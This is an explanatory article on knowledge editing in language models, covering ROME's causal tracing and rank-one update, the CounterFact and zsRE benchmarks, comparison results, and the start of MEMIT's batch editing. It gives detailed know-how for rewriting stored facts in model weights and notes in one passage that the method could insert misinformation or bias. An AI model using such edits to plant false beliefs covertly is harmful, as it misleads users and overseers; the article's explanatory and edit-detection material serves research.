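# Model editing of large language models: what factual edits can change, and why they struggle to encode preferences

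## What is a factual edit, and how is its success measured?

Model editing, often called knowledge editing, is a set of techniques for changing what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. A common example is the Space Needle, the observation tower in Seattle. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT-style model continues with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate its method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a small part of the model so that it continues with "Paris" instead.

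Several other outputs should change with that one. The model should also answer "Paris" when the question about the tower's location is reworded, and "France" when asked which country the tower is in. It should still place Pike Place Market in Seattle, and its prose should be no worse than before. Researchers developed editing for facts of this kind, where one answer replaces another. It is harder to say whether the same tools can also store a preference, which may be weak or strong, or hold for only one user. The answer depends on what an edit is and what the usual tests measure.

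### Why edit a model

A model stops learning new facts when its training ends. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a model from 2019 that still ranks Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the British prime minister. Models can also get facts wrong from the start. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) edits a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia so that it gives "Windhoek".

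Retraining on corrected data would fix both, but De Cao and colleagues call it often unfeasible, because few organisations can repeat training at that scale. Workarounds that avoid retraining have their own weaknesses. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) notes that hand-written rules can overrule the model on known bad inputs, but fail when a user rephrases the question. A developer can also put the correct fact into the prompt, but the model's output does not always follow it. De Cao and colleagues also argue for keeping the change narrow, because a company may have analysed and tested its model's predictions at length, and any prediction that shifts by accident undoes some of that work.

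### What an edit acts on

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. GPT-2 XL, the model with 1.5 billion weights on which Meng and colleagues ran most of their tests, has 48 layers.

Every layer adds two vectors to the hidden state that it receives. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from the MLP module, the feed-forward part of the layer, which works on one token's vector at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Writing *h* for the hidden state, *a* for the attention output, *m* for the MLP output and *l* for the layer, the rule is

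h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token in its vocabulary. Saying that a model "knows" where the Space Needle is means that it gives "Seattle" a high probability after a suitable prompt.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of new examples. For each example, it computes a gradient, which gives the direction to move every weight to make the wanted output more probable, and then moves the weights a short way in that direction. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a lighter variant that freezes the original weights and trains small add-ons to some of the weight matrices. Each add-on is the product of two narrow matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than the matrix they modify. LoRA was not designed for correcting single facts, but *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct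 Hallucinations?* (2024) tests it as an editing method alongside ROME and its successor MEMIT.

### Fact tuples and edit scope

ROME and most later work represent a fact as a tuple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object with a target object, written o*, here "Paris". A prompt then states the subject and relation in ordinary language and leaves the model to fill in the object. The format allows one correct object per prompt, and the formal definition by Mazzia and colleagues requires that two edit requests with the same input have the same output.

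The edit scope is the set of inputs on which the edit ought to change the answer. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the inputs whose true label the edit affects, which include more than rewordings of the edit. If the edit makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the scope includes "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and a true-or-false question about Theresa May. The paper calls these hard in-scope examples because their correct answers, "the UK" and "false", differ from the answer given in the edit. A hard out-of-scope example looks related to the edit but should keep its old answer. For example, an edit about the class of the ship USS Lawrence should not change the answer to a question about the class of USS Sumner.

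They also concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. For example, moving the Space Needle to Paris clearly changes its country and time zone. But the tower was built for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair, and the tuple doesn't specify whether the fair moves too.

### The five measures

How far an edit should reach is a matter of judgement, so researchers test it with samples. They usually make one edit, run the tests, restore the original weights and go on to the next fact. Meng and colleagues built the CounterFact dataset for this purpose. Tests for the Space Needle edit, modelled on its records, could run as follows.

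| Measure | Test prompt | Wanted result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The Space Needle is located in the city of | Paris |
| Generalisation | To visit the Space Needle, you have to travel to the city of | Paris |
| Specificity | Pike Place Market is located in the city of | Seattle, as before |
| Portability | The country in which the Space Needle stands is | France |
| Fluency | The Space Needle is surrounded by | Varied, readable text |

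Papers use different names for these measures. Efficacy is also called reliability, generalisation is called generality or paraphrase, and specificity is called locality. Papers also score the measures differently, which matters more than the names when comparing results.

The strict form of efficacy requires the target object to be the model's most probable answer. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) checks this for each token of the expected answer and averages the results. CounterFact uses a lenient form, which requires only that the target object become more probable than the original one. A model that gave the target 2% and the original 1% would pass, even if it ranked another answer first. The unedited GPT-2 XL already passes in 22.2% of the records, so Meng and colleagues also report the average gap between the two probabilities.

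Some measures of specificity check whether unrelated answers stay the same after an edit, while others check whether they stay correct. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts how often the output on an unrelated input matches the output before the edit, so a model that repeats an old mistake passes. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) makes the same comparison token by token. CounterFact instead checks whether the true object of a neighbouring subject is still more probable than the target object.

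Yao and colleagues introduced portability because the rewordings in earlier tests often changed little of substance. They test it in three ways:

- replacing the subject with an alias or synonym;
- reversing the relation, to see whether the new object now points back to the subject;
- posing a question that needs one further step, such as the tower's country.

The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example of the last kind. After an edit changes who the President of the USA is, the model's answer about the president's party should change too. Later papers also report portability but test it with different mixes of questions. *EAMET* (2025) combines aliases, reasoning questions and other facts that the edit should logically change, while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* uses only one-step reasoning questions on some datasets and a wider set on others.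 Portability scores from different papers may therefore measure different things, and researchers dispute how well any of these tests capture the consequences of an edit.

A fluency score can reveal damage that single-word answers cannot show. Meng and colleagues let the edited model write freely and compute the entropy of its two-word and three-word sequences, −Σ f(k) log₂ f(k), where f(k) is the relative frequency of sequence *k*. Repetitive text scores low. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, De Cao and colleagues' editor produced a passage that ended with the word "medicine" written five times. Models edited with this method averaged 586.6 on CounterFact, against 626.6 for the unedited model. The measure is coarse, however. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text less fluent than text from a model fine-tuned in one layer, a difference the entropy score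 had missed.

Meng and colleagues compare editors by the harmonic mean of the efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-2 XL scored 100.0 on efficacy, 87.9 on generalisation and 40.4 on specificity, for an overall score of 65.1.

### The two standard datasets

*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced the older of the two datasets, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), which was originally meant for extracting facts from text by asking questions. Crowd workers wrote question templates such as "Where did x graduate from?", and 1,192 templates covering 120 relations passed checking. Filling these in with subjects from Wikidata and pairing them with sentences from Wikipedia produced more than 30 million examples.

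De Cao and colleagues adapted zsRE for editing, using each question as the prompt and its answer as the target object. A typical record has the question "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", the answer 1958, a rewording of the question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike in Australia. The dataset is still in use. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) takes a question from it about the programming language of OpenCV, a software library.

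Meng and colleagues criticized the use of unrelated questions to test an edit. Mitchell and colleagues had added this test for the MEND editor, drawing another item from the dataset at random. The unedited GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly, and after editing by any of seven methods it answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. These results make every editor look almost perfectly specific, but a random question is seldom about anything similar to the edited subject, and Meng and colleagues expected damage to fall mostly on similar subjects. The low starting accuracy probably hides some damage as well, since an edit cannot spoil an answer that was already wrong.

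CounterFact tests nearby subjects directly. It has 21,919 records, each of which proposes a false fact as the edit. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. That record includes two paraphrase prompts and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. Meng and colleagues found the neighbours by searching Wikidata for subjects that share the original object, because they expected the model to represent such subjects with similar vectors. Other prompts, such as one about restaurants around the headquarters, elicit longer text.

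On these neighbourhood prompts, plain fine-tuning of one layer lowered GPT-2 XL's score from 78.1 to 40.4, whereas on zsRE the same method lowered the score by one percentage point. The scores are on different scales, since zsRE counts correct answers and CounterFact compares two probabilities, but the gap between the two drops is far too large to be explained by the difference in scale.

The facts in CounterFact are deliberately false. Earlier benchmarks often used target facts that the model already rated as likely, which made editing easier. Because the false objects in CounterFact start out improbable, a high score is better evidence that the edit caused the change.

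### The main kinds of editor

The simplest approach is to fine-tune one layer, training its weights on the new fact until the target object becomes probable, but this tends to overfit. On CounterFact, Yao and colleagues found that fine-tuning selected layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, got the new fact right in 99.90% of cases but left only 1.02% of unrelated answers unchanged. Limiting how far each weight can move preserves neighbouring facts better but reduces generalisation. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 XL, the limit raised specificity from 40.4 to 70.3 and cut generalisation from 87.9 to 48.7.

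A learned editor is a second, smaller network trained to produce the weight change. MEND, the editor from *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the fine-tuning gradient for the new fact and transforms it into a more targeted update. Its training rewards the target answer on a reworded question and penalises any change in the model's output on a randomly chosen input. Once trained, MEND is fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports 98.25 seconds for 10,000 edits on GPT-J. But the training takes hours or days, and each new base model needs its own editor.

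External-memory methods leave the model's weights unchanged. SERAC, the system from *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, stores each edit as text and uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest estimate is at least 0.5, a separate model generates the answer from the input and that edit; otherwise the original model generates it. Other external-memory systems retrieve the relevant edit and place it in the prompt.

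Locate-then-edit methods find the layers that recall a fact, then calculate new weights for them. One such method, ROME, has no training phase and edits one fact at a time. Each edit takes about 4 seconds on GPT-J, and 10,000 facts take 12.29 hours. MEMIT, the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the idea to thousands of facts in a single update.

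## How does ROME find and rewrite a single fact?

ROME grew out of research into where language models store facts. To find which part of GPT-2 XL supplies "Seattle" when the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", Meng and colleagues disturbed its hidden states and measured how the answer changed. The results pointed to MLP modules in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They tested this by rewriting the weights of one such module so that the same prompt produces a different answer.

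### Causal tracing

The search procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times on one prompt:

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which subject the prompt names, and it usually gives a wrong answer.
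- In the corrupted run with restoration, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the hidden state with the one from the clean run. The later layers then continue from this mixture.

If restoring a single clean state brings back "Seattle" while the noise still affects the other states, the answer depends on information in that state. Repeating the last run for each token and layer shows which states matter.

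The total effect is the probability of the correct object in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the correct object after restoring that state, minus its probability in the corrupted run. Suppose the correct object, "Seattle", has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% after restoring one state. The total effect is then 50 percentage points, and the indirect effect of that state is 30 percentage points.

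Meng and colleagues drew the noise from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. With much less noise, the model still answered nearly as well as before, which left too small a gap for comparing states.

### What tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL already completes correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The probability of the correct object averaged 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

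Restoring one hidden state recovered much of this loss in two places. One was the last token of the prompt, in the top layers, which was expected because the model makes its prediction from that token's final state. The other was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, nearly half of the total effect. A token's state cannot include information from later tokens, so in "The Space Needle is in downtown", the state at "Needle" cannot reflect "is in downtown", the words that determine which fact about the tower is needed.

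To separate the two kinds of module, the researchers restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring any one module had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP modules had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, for a window centred on layer 17, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

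Another experiment tested the role of the MLP modules more directly. The researchers restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, whereas restoring one in a higher layer helped almost as much as before. So a clean state from a low layer is useful only if the MLP modules above it can process it, while a state from a higher layer already contains what those modules would have added. Freezing the attention outputs in the same way did not produce this difference between low and high layers.

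Some facts differ from the average pattern. For the manufacturer of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died it was mainly the title "Madame". ROME still edits at the last subject token in every case.

### The hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used these results to form a hypothesis about how the model stores facts. An MLP module in a middle layer receives a vector that encodes the subject and returns a vector that carries properties of that subject. These output vectors add up over the middle layers. Attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model converts it into a prediction.

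They also conjectured that any one of the middle modules could store any fact equally well. They based this on an earlier finding that reordering transformer layers changes a model's behaviour very little. The conjecture explains why ROME writes a whole fact into one module, even though the tracing effect appeared only across ten layers.

### Later checks on causal tracing

Meng and colleagues obtained a similar map for GPT-J and for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, although attention in the first layers played a larger part there than in GPT-2 XL. The map changed little when they corrupted the token after the subject as well.

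The method of corrupting the subject makes more difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. They compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring windows of MLP layers at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapping the subject did not. Across window sizes, the peak under noise was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise produces internal states that don't occur in normal use, which may distort the result. They do not conclude that the peak under noise is an illusion, and in some arithmetic tasks on GPT-J, swapping gave the sharper peak.

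*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) adopted the swap and still found strong effects at the last subject token. Bau is also an author of the ROME paper. The main test model, Mamba-2.8b, has no attention or MLP modules, so the result suggests that the early site is not unique to transformers. However, unlike a transformer's MLP modules, none of Mamba's components was active only at that site.

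Results for the Qwen models conflict. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts per model and confirmed the early MLP pattern in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and in a DeepSeek model built on it, attention in the earliest layers had the larger effect. Freezing that attention barely reduced the effect, which seemed to contradict the finding, but a harsher test that set module outputs to zero over five layers at a time supported it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports early attention effects in Qwen, but they are secondary. In all four models it traces, the main early effect still comes from the MLP modules at the last subject token.

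### The MLP module as a memory

ROME changes only W, the second of the two matrices in an MLP module. The key is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector that W returns. In the GPT-2 models, the key has four times as many entries as the value.

Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. A matrix can store pairs of keys and values if multiplying it by a stored key gives approximately the right value. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the corresponding columns of V, the best memory is the W that minimizes the total squared error between WK and V. Every weight contributes to many pairs, so adding a pair disturbs the others, and the task is to keep that disturbance small.

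ROME computes a key k* for the subject, searches for a value v* that makes the model produce the target object, and changes the weight matrix W so that it maps k* to v*.

### Choosing the key

The key should represent the subject wherever it appears, but the vector at the subject's last token depends on the text before it. ROME therefore puts short random texts in front of the subject, records the key after each, and takes the average:

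k* = (1/N) Σ k(xⱼ + s),

where s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N random prefixes that the model itself generates, and k(·) is the vector that enters W at the last token of s. The main text of the paper mentions 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens. The appendix instead describes 20, ten of them with 5 tokens and ten with 10. The exact number seems to matter little, since tripling the 20 left the overall CounterFact score at 89.2, but omitting the prefixes lowered it to 86.1.

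The edit affects a new prompt only to the extent that the subject's key in that prompt resembles k*. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines this in layers 5 to 25 of GPT-J by comparing the subject's key in the editing prompt with its key in a reworded prompt, for 500 cases. It concludes that ROME's update is sensitive to changes in the key, and links this to poor generalisation when the edit is made in a higher layer.

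The key contains no information about a relation that comes after the subject in the prompt. After the Space Needle edit, the module returns nearly the same vector at "Needle" whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, its height or its architect. That vector must contain both the new location and everything else the model needs from the module about the tower.

### Choosing the value

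ROME finds v* by trial and correction. It replaces the module's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector z, runs the rest of the model, and adjusts z to lower the following score:

−(1/N) Σ log P_z[o* | xⱼ + p] + λ · D(P_z[· | p′] ‖ P[· | p′]).

Here p is the editing prompt, P_z is the model's output with z in place, and P is its output without z. The first term falls as the target object o* becomes more probable after the editing prompt, again with the random prefixes in front. The second term guards against what Meng and colleagues call essence drift. It uses a prompt p′ of the form "{subject} is a", here "The Space Needle is a". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart, so the score rises if z changes how the model would continue p′. The model should still describe the Space Needle as a tower,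 even though the edit moves it to Paris.

The weight λ is 100, so even a slight drift raises the score substantially. The search takes at most 20 steps and stops early if the score falls to 0.05. The model's weights don't change during the search.

The first term keeps decreasing as the probability of o* rises towards 100%. Even if the second term were zero, a score of 0.05 would require an average probability of about 95% for o*. The formula can't target an intermediate probability, such as 60% for Paris and 40% for Seattle, but this does no harm for a fact with one right answer.

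### Inserting the fact

The last step needs a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk* = v*, and which still fits the old pairs as well as possible. Meng and colleagues assume that the existing W is already the best fit for the old pairs. By the standard rule for least squares, it then satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, with C = KKᵀ.

The symbol ᵀ turns columns into rows. The new matrix must minimise the same error under the extra condition Ŵk* = v*. A Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for minimising something under a condition, adds one term to the rule:

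ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

The vector Λ is still unknown. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, which is convenient, because nobody has a list of the values that training stored in the matrix. What remains is (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C gives the update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

Putting this into the condition Ŵk* = v* fixes Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

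The numerator is the difference between the value the module should return for k* and the one it returns now. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited module returns exactly the intended value for k*. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

For any other key k, the edit changes the output by Λ multiplied by the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so the changes all lie along Λ and differ only in size and sign. If a subject's key is close to the Space Needle's, its output is also pushed partly towards Paris. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts test for this effect.

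### A worked example

A memory with two inputs and two outputs is small enough to calculate by hand. Let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. Let C be the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1), so ordinary keys are large along the first axis and small along the second. The edit should make the key k* = (1, 1) return v* = (3, 1).

1. The inverse of C is diag(0.25, 1), so C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1).
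2. The denominator is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
3. The output must change by v* − Wk* = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).
4. Dividing by 1.25 gives Λ = (1.6, 0).
5. The update Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is [[0.4, 1.6], [0, 0]], so the new matrix is [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]].

Multiplying the new matrix by (1, 1) gives (3, 1), as required. The table shows the edit's effect on two other keys. It also shows the effect of using the identity matrix in place of C, which makes the new W [[2, 1], [0, 1]].

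| Key | Output before | Output after the edit | Output with C replaced by the identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited key (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Common key (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Rare key (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.6, 1) | (1, 1) |

With C, the output for the common key changes by 0.4 and the output for the rare key by 1.6. Without C, both change by 1. Both matrices store the new pair exactly and differ only in how much they change the outputs for other keys.

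### What C is for

C records which directions the model's keys usually occupy, and the update uses it to put most of the disturbance in directions few keys occupy. In the example, ordinary keys have an average squared size of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The average squared disturbance is therefore 4 × 0.4² + 1 × 1.6² = 3.2 with C, and 4 × 1² + 1 × 1² = 5 without it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proved that among all rank-one updates that make k* return v*, ROME's adds the least total variance to the module's output, if the keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C. Their proof does not assume that W was already a perfect least-squares memory, which is hard to check for a trained network. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) similarly describes C⁻¹ as suppressing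 change along directions crowded with existing keys and amplifying it along sparse ones.

Since the true list of stored keys is unknown, Meng and colleagues estimate C from 100,000 key vectors, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The sample includes every token, not just the names of subjects. They only need to estimate C up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels between Λ and C⁻¹k*. Because the sample comes from Wikipedia, ROME gives little protection to directions that are rare there, even if they are important for other kinds of text.

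### A discrepancy in the released code

The code that Meng and colleagues released differs slightly from their formula. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that it uses the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt, without prefixes, in others. The denominator then combines two different keys. It would always be positive if both keys were the same, but with different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. Gupta and colleagues traced certain rare edits that wreck the whole model to this mismatch. Such edits are particularly dangerous when many edits are made in sequence.

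For most single edits, the mismatch makes little difference to the scores. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 separate CounterFact edits with each version. On GPT-2 XL, the released code scored 89.35 overall and the corrected version, r-ROME, scored 89.18. On GPT-J, r-ROME scored 92.22 and the released code 89.32, but Meng and colleagues had measured 91.5 with the released code, so the real gain may be smaller.

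### What the update leaves in the weights

ROME's update is large and has rank one, so it is often visible in the edited matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split edited matrices by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts ordered by strength. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest part had nearly the same direction as ROME's update, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the strongest parts.

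Deleting the strongest part of an edited matrix can often undo the edit, even when the edit is unknown. In GPT-2 XL, this restored the original answer in 87% of 310 cases, and deleting the eleven strongest parts restored it in about 95%. The best results were 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63% for Qwen 2.5. Youssef and colleagues also trained the rest of the model to predict the target object directly from an edited matrix. After ROME edits, this worked in 99.4% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 91.2% for Qwen 2.5. They attribute this mainly to the edit making the target object too probable.

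These tests used only edits that had succeeded, so they do not measure how often ROME works on the newer models.

### Which layer and token to edit

If the hypothesis is right, edits should work best where tracing found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues tested this by applying ROME at different layers of GPT-2 XL, with keys taken from different tokens. Edits worked best with keys from the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was best at layer 18, which is the layer ROME uses for this model. Keys from earlier or later tokens gave edits that generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

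They also edited attention weights at layer 33, near the peak for attention, using constrained fine-tuning. Both methods could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt matched the edit. But when the prompt asked what the Eiffel Tower is, the attention-edited model's output described it as a symbol of France, while the ROME model's output described it as the symbol of Rome.

Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that facts are stored where tracing had found them. However, Sen Sharma and colleagues got high scores from edits at many early and middle layers in Mamba, and later researchers dispute whether tracing is a good guide to the best layer to edit.

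### The 2022 results

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on CounterFact, using 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. The table shows the main results. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much each weight can change.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
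| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

All the editors could insert the fact, but their results differed on other prompts. Both kinds of fine-tuning sacrificed either generalisation or specificity, most sharply in GPT-J. ROME did well on both, and in GPT-2 XL it lowered the neighbourhood score only from 78.1 to 75.4.

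MEND's scores come from a version trained on a general text task. When Meng and colleagues trained it on CounterFact itself, its generalisation in GPT-2 XL rose to 97.0, but its specificity fell to 5.5. The methods' results were closer on zsRE, where ROME gave the new answer in 99.8% of cases but handled rewordings less well than the learned editors trained on that dataset.

These percentages come from CounterFact's lenient test, so the magnitude scores, which measure the average gap between the probabilities of the new and true objects, add detail. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, the efficacy magnitude was 97.9 percentage points, so the edited model was almost certain of the new object when given the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase magnitude was 62.7, so the new fact was much less firm when the prompt was reworded, though the score was still well above those of fine-tuning (46.6), constrained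 fine-tuning (28.9) and MEND (12.2). For neighbouring subjects, the true object led the false one by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 before the edit.

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are small by the standards of 2026. ROME also scored well on two smaller GPT-2 models, 87.4 on the one with 345 million weights and 88.2 on the one with 774 million. The 2022 results show that ROME works on models of this family and size when it makes one edit at a time.

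### Free text and human ratings

Longer passages written by an edited model reveal more about an edit's effects than single answers do. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the ROME version of GPT-2 XL wrote that he often worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Like the unedited model, it described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the model placed Loch Lomond near the island, which shows that it could combine the new location with information it had already learned about Scotland.

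Essence drift occurred despite the penalty. When Meng and colleagues changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, one passage generated by GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. GPT-J, the larger model, still described it as a game.

Fifteen volunteers ranked passages from the unedited GPT-2 XL, the ROME version and the version with constrained fine-tuning. Across 50 edits, they made 150 judgements of consistency with the new fact and 150 of fluency. They were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's text more consistent with the fact than the fine-tuned model's text, but 1.3 times less likely to find it more fluent.

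One edit changed the sport of the ice hockey player Marián Hossa to baseball. In ROME's passage, he regretted that he lacked a good fastball, and all three raters who saw the passage judged it the most consistent. The passage also described him as the first African-American in the big leagues, which neither the edit nor his real biography supports.

### Limits that the authors state

ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues presented it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update models. Each edit also works in only one direction, so a model that has learned a new location for a tower may not name the tower when asked what stands there.

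Meng and colleagues studied only factual associations of the subject–relation–object kind, not other kinds of learned belief such as logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also say they do not fully understand how the vectors that represent a subject's properties are organised. ROME searches for a value vector that works, which does not require knowing what the individual numbers in the vector mean.

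"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also warns that after a successful edit, the model makes up plausible details that fit the new fact but are probably false, as in the Hossa passage. Someone could also use the method to insert misinformation or bias deliberately. For both reasons, the paper advises against relying on large language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings.

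## How do MEMIT and later methods write many facts?

To store many facts with ROME, a developer has to run it repeatedly on the same weights, and the model soon breaks down. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that ROME did well on GPT-J for up to 10 facts but was already degrading at 32. After 10,000 zsRE edits, the model gave the new answer to 21.0% of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 27.0% to 0.9%. r-ROME fixes an error in ROME's released code but still handles only one fact per update.

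MEMIT calculates a single update for the whole set of facts, but it no longer requires the edited matrix to return each new value exactly.

### Why the exact constraint is hard to keep

ROME's formula follows from one condition, Ŵk* = v*. A batch needs one such condition for each fact. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys, let the columns of V₁ be the values that the matrix should return for them, and let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the gap between those values and the current outputs. One Lagrange multiplier per fact then gives

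Ŵ = W + R(K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀC⁻¹.

For a single fact, this is ROME's update, so in theory the exact constraint extends to batches. According to Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, at least one editor that writes thousands of facts at once, EMMET, keeps ROME's equality constraint.

The difficulty comes from similar keys. The formula needs the inverse of K₁ᵀC⁻¹K₁, which doesn't exist if two keys are identical and has very large entries if they are nearly identical. Suppose two subjects in the two-input memory from the ROME example have the keys (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). One edit should raise the first output by 1, and the other should lower it by 1. The only change to the first row of the matrix that does both is (1, −20). The output for the rare key (0, 1) then changes by 20, compared with 1.6 after the single ROME edit.

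*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, in which one part preserves old associations and the other memorises new ones. ROME requires the new associations to hold exactly. MEMIT relaxes this condition by minimising a squared error, which has a closed-form solution for any number of facts. In the example above, with the same C, the least-squares solution moves the rare key's output by only 0.1, but it changes the outputs for the two edited keys by less than 0.01, so both edits fail.

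### How MEMIT calculates the update

MEMIT first uses causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. On GPT-J, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* traced 501 facts that the model already completed correctly and measured how much the effect of each hidden state depended on the MLP modules above it. The dependence faded after layer 8. ROME uses a similar test to choose one layer, but MEMIT edits the whole range, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

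MEMIT then finds a target state for each fact. At the last token of the subject, in the last layer of the range, it searches for a vector δ that makes the target object probable when added to the hidden state h, giving the target state z = h + δ. The search minimises the first term of ROME's score, again averaged over random prefixes. ROME's target is the output of one MLP module, while MEMIT's is the full hidden state, to which every earlier layer has contributed.

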